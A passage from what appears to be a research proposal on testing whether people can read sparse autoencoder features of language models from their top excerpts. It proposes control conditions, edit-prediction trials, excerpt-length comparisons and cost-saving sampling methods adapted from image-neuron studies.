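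Online studies also need a way to remove careless participants. The image study excluded anyone who failed more than one of five obvious trials. This is better than excluding people for low scores on the real trials, which would raise the average score. In a text study, participants can also paste the passages into a chatbot. Displaying the text as an image makes this slightly harder, but testing a supervised group in a laboratory would be the best check.

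### Five control conditions

The controls use the strongest queries and change one thing at a time. The last two columns apply the thresholds of 5 and 10 points.

| Condition | What it isolates | Counts for transfer | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| No references | What people can guess from the queries alone | Accuracy near 50%, as with photographs | Within 5 points of the main condition |
| Random directions in the same layer | How readable any direction's top excerpts are | Features at least 10 points ahead | Features less than 5 points ahead |
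| Features of a randomly initialised model | Whether readable features reflect anything the model learned | Trained model at least 10 points ahead on same-word pairs | Less than 5 points ahead |
| References from a second corpus | Themes that belong to the corpus, not the feature | Accuracy falls by less than 5 points | It falls by 10 points or more |
| Neurons in the same layer | The kind of unit, apart from the medium | About 80%, as with image channels | Below 70% |

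The accuracy of the group without references is the real chance level, because passages differ in how eventful they are and people may well guess that a feature activates more strongly on the more distinctive one.

The researchers would set a cut-off for each random direction so that it is active as often as the feature it replaces. Annotators found themes in random directions of BERT as often as in its neurons, but they never had to predict anything. If people can predict when random directions are active nearly as well as they can for sparse features, the success is real, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder found anything special.

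Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare features with those of randomly initialised models and measure how abstract the features are. Same-word pairs are one way to measure abstractness. Many features of a random model respond to a single token wherever it appears, so they will have no same-word pairs. The share of features that do have them is therefore a result in itself, and researchers can measure it without participants.

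In the second-corpus condition, the queries stay the same and the references change. For example, people might learn a feature from program code and then judge passages from novels. Some features will barely activate on the second corpus, and the researchers should exclude them because weak references alone could lower accuracy.

The neuron condition gives the most direct comparison with the image experiments. A neuron may have some activation on every token, so researchers have to match it to a feature by rank. If the feature's query is in the top 0.01% of tokens, the neuron's query should be too, and the other query can come from the middle of the neuron's range. If researchers tested only neurons, a low score could be due to the difficulty of reading text or to the kind of unit. If people do well on features and badly on neurons, reading text is probably not the obstacle.

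### Which edit lowers the activation more?

In text, changing a word is the counterpart of covering part of a photograph. Participants would see the nine references and two copies of a new excerpt with its peak token marked. Each copy would have a different word replaced, and participants would choose the replacement that lowers the activation at the marked token more.

To build a trial, a program tries several fluent replacements for each word in a text and records the average drop in the feature's activation. It then makes two copies of the text, changing the word with the largest drop in one and the word with the smallest drop in the other. Several replacements are needed for each word because a single one might itself activate the feature.

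In half the trials, one of the edits may change the marked token. Many features respond to a single word, so these trials will often be easy. In the other half, both edits change only earlier words, which matches the image task much more closely. A few extra trials could put one edit after the marked token, where it can't have any effect, to identify participants who choose it because they have misread how the model works.

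The trials should also avoid pairs in which one edit barely differs from the other. If $a_0$ is the original activation, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activations after the weaker and stronger edits, the relative difference is

$$\Delta = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{a_0}$$

In the image experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues found that this difference varied widely, even though every photograph activated its unit strongly. A sparse feature can have zero activation, so a minimum of 0.5 is realistic for text.

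Simple rules could account for many correct answers, as they did with images. For text, the rules might be to choose the edit nearest the mark or the edit that removes the rarer word. Researchers can calculate how well these rules do before they recruit anyone, and replace the pairs if either rule scores far above 50%. They also need a group that sees no references. Each person should see only one kind of reference, as in the image experiment, so that later researchers can add a condition without repeating the others.

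Reference images added only 6 to 8 points on the image task. A gain of less than 10 points on the trials that leave the marked token alone would be evidence that the image result applies to text, because it would mean that people learn little about causes from top excerpts, as they do from top photographs. A gain of 20 points or more would be evidence against this. The score on the other half of the trials shouldn't affect the conclusion, since images have no equivalent of a single visible word that decides the answer.

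### Excerpt length and shading

Another experiment would vary the length and shading of the references. They could be 17, 32 or 128 tokens long, with ordinary shading, shading on the words that caused the activation, or no shading, giving nine combinations. The queries should stay at 128 tokens so that they seldom leave out the cause of the activation.

Each trial would take about 1.3 minutes with the shortest excerpts, 1.7 with the middle length and 4.4 with the longest. People could therefore score better with longer excerpts just because they spend more time on the feature. A fairer test would keep the amount of text constant by comparing 9 excerpts of 128 tokens, 36 of 32 and 68 of 17. Dashboard designers have to choose between options like these. Short excerpts will probably be better for features that respond to one word, and long ones for features that depend on distant context.

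Shading the causes has a clear counterpart in the image experiments, where blurring everything except the most important patch didn't help. That result carries over to text if shading the causes improves accuracy by less than 5 points over ordinary shading. An improvement of at least 10 points would count against transfer, and would most likely come from features whose cause is some way before the peak token. The comparison would be worth repeating on the edit task, since the image version of that task included the blurred photographs.

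The unshaded excerpts are the fairest match for the photographs in the forced-choice task, which had no shading. If people do much worse without shading, part of any success with dashboards comes from the shading rather than the choice of examples. Excerpt length has no real counterpart in the image experiments, so the result of varying it would only help people design dashboards.

### Top excerpts or a spread?

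An experiment with three groups could show whether top examples cause any drop in accuracy on weaker queries, a question the image study left open. One group would see nine top excerpts, another would see nine spread across the feature's activation range, and the third would see nine from the same activation level as the query.

All three groups judge weakly activating queries. If reference excerpts from the same activation level help readers no more than top excerpts do, weak activations are hard to recognise whichever examples the reader has seen. The same three groups could also judge photographs, which takes much less time, to show whether the difficulty has the same cause in images and text.

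The researchers should space the excerpts in the spread evenly by activation strength, not by rank. If weak activations far outnumber strong ones, nine excerpts at equal steps in rank would nearly all be weak.

Showing excerpts from across the activation range may improve readers' accuracy on weak activations and reduce it on strong ones, so experiments should compare average accuracy over all the text on which the feature is active. For example, top excerpts might lead to 90% accuracy on the strongest tenth of activations and 70% on the rest, while a spread leads to 85% and 78%. The averages are 72% and about 79%, so the spread is better overall even though it does worse on the strong activations that dashboards now show.

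If the spread helps by 10 points or more on weak queries, that would count against applying the image results to dashboards, because almost all of those results come from top examples. If it helps by less than 5 points, the usual top excerpts are probably good enough, and the image results are a better guide.

### Lowering the cost

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of image neurons, suggests how researchers could test people on a feature's whole range without paying for thousands of answers. Raters read a short description of a neuron and selected the photographs that contained the concept. The description's score was the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activation over a whole dataset. Rating all 50,000 photographs for one description would cost about $600, but the researchers reduced the cost of such a study about 40-fold.

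About 13-fold of the saving comes from choosing which photographs to show. Most concepts are rare, so a random sample contains few examples of them. The most efficient method samples each photograph in proportion to

$$|\bar a \cdot \bar c|$$

where $\bar a$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar c$ is whether the concept is present, both measured relative to their averages and spreads. Nobody knows $c$ before the raters answer, so the researchers used estimates from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They drew one photograph in five at random in case SigLIP was wrong, and then weighted the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. Because of the random fifth, no answer can count more than five times its normal weight.

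The remaining factor of about three comes from combining the ratings with Bayes' rule. Raters were wrong about 23% of the time. If a concept is present in 5% of photographs and two of three raters say yes, one yes and the no cancel out, and the other yes multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. The probability that the concept is present is then only about 15%, although a majority vote would count it as present. If all three raters say yes, the probability is about 66%.

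Together, these methods reduced the estimated cost about 42-fold, from about $90,000 to $2,160 for 1,000 descriptions, each with 180 photographs and three ratings per photograph. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), estimated the saving at about 150-fold. It also estimated an error rate of 13% from a test on five neurons, whereas the later test used ten.

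Sparse text features need this kind of sampling even more than image neurons do. If a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, a random sample of 180 tokens has an 84% chance of including no activation at all. Researchers would also need a replacement for SigLIP that works on text, such as a language model that reads the references and predicts whether a marked token activates the feature. Without one, they could sample by activation alone, which Oikarinen and colleagues found worked much better than random sampling, though less well than using SigLIP.

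How well guided sampling works depends heavily on the quality of the guide. It lowered the average relative error from 68% to 9% on neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, but only from 27.1% to 26.8% on those where SigLIP did little better than guess. A text version would probably help most with features that language models already recognise well, and little with the ones most likely to mislead people.

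Reading time also adds to the cost. Raters needed about 15 seconds for 15 photographs, whereas 15 excerpts of 32 tokens take about 90 seconds to read. At the same hourly pay, a text study of the same size would cost about $13,000.

The method for combining ratings is less suitable for the core study. Oikarinen and colleagues treat raters' mistakes as noise, but a test of how well people read excerpts needs to measure those mistakes. Starting from a model's guess, as they did with SigLIP, would also mix the model's knowledge into the human score. The forced-choice test should therefore keep each person's individual answers. Combined ratings would be useful for a different test, in which some people write descriptions from the top excerpts and others check them against the feature's whole range.

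The results of that test could be compared with those of the crowd study on images, where the best method, the only one designed to describe a neuron's whole range, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. Similar correlations for text descriptions would be evidence that the image findings transfer to language models. Averages above 0.5, which only a few image neurons reached, would be evidence against transfer, and Oikarinen and colleagues do expect that top examples may describe sparse features better than ordinary neurons.

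It may be worth paying more for careful readers. The online raters reached only 0.19 for one network and 0.27 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate test with clearer concepts, online raters reached 0.40, while three of the researchers reached 0.77 on the same neurons.
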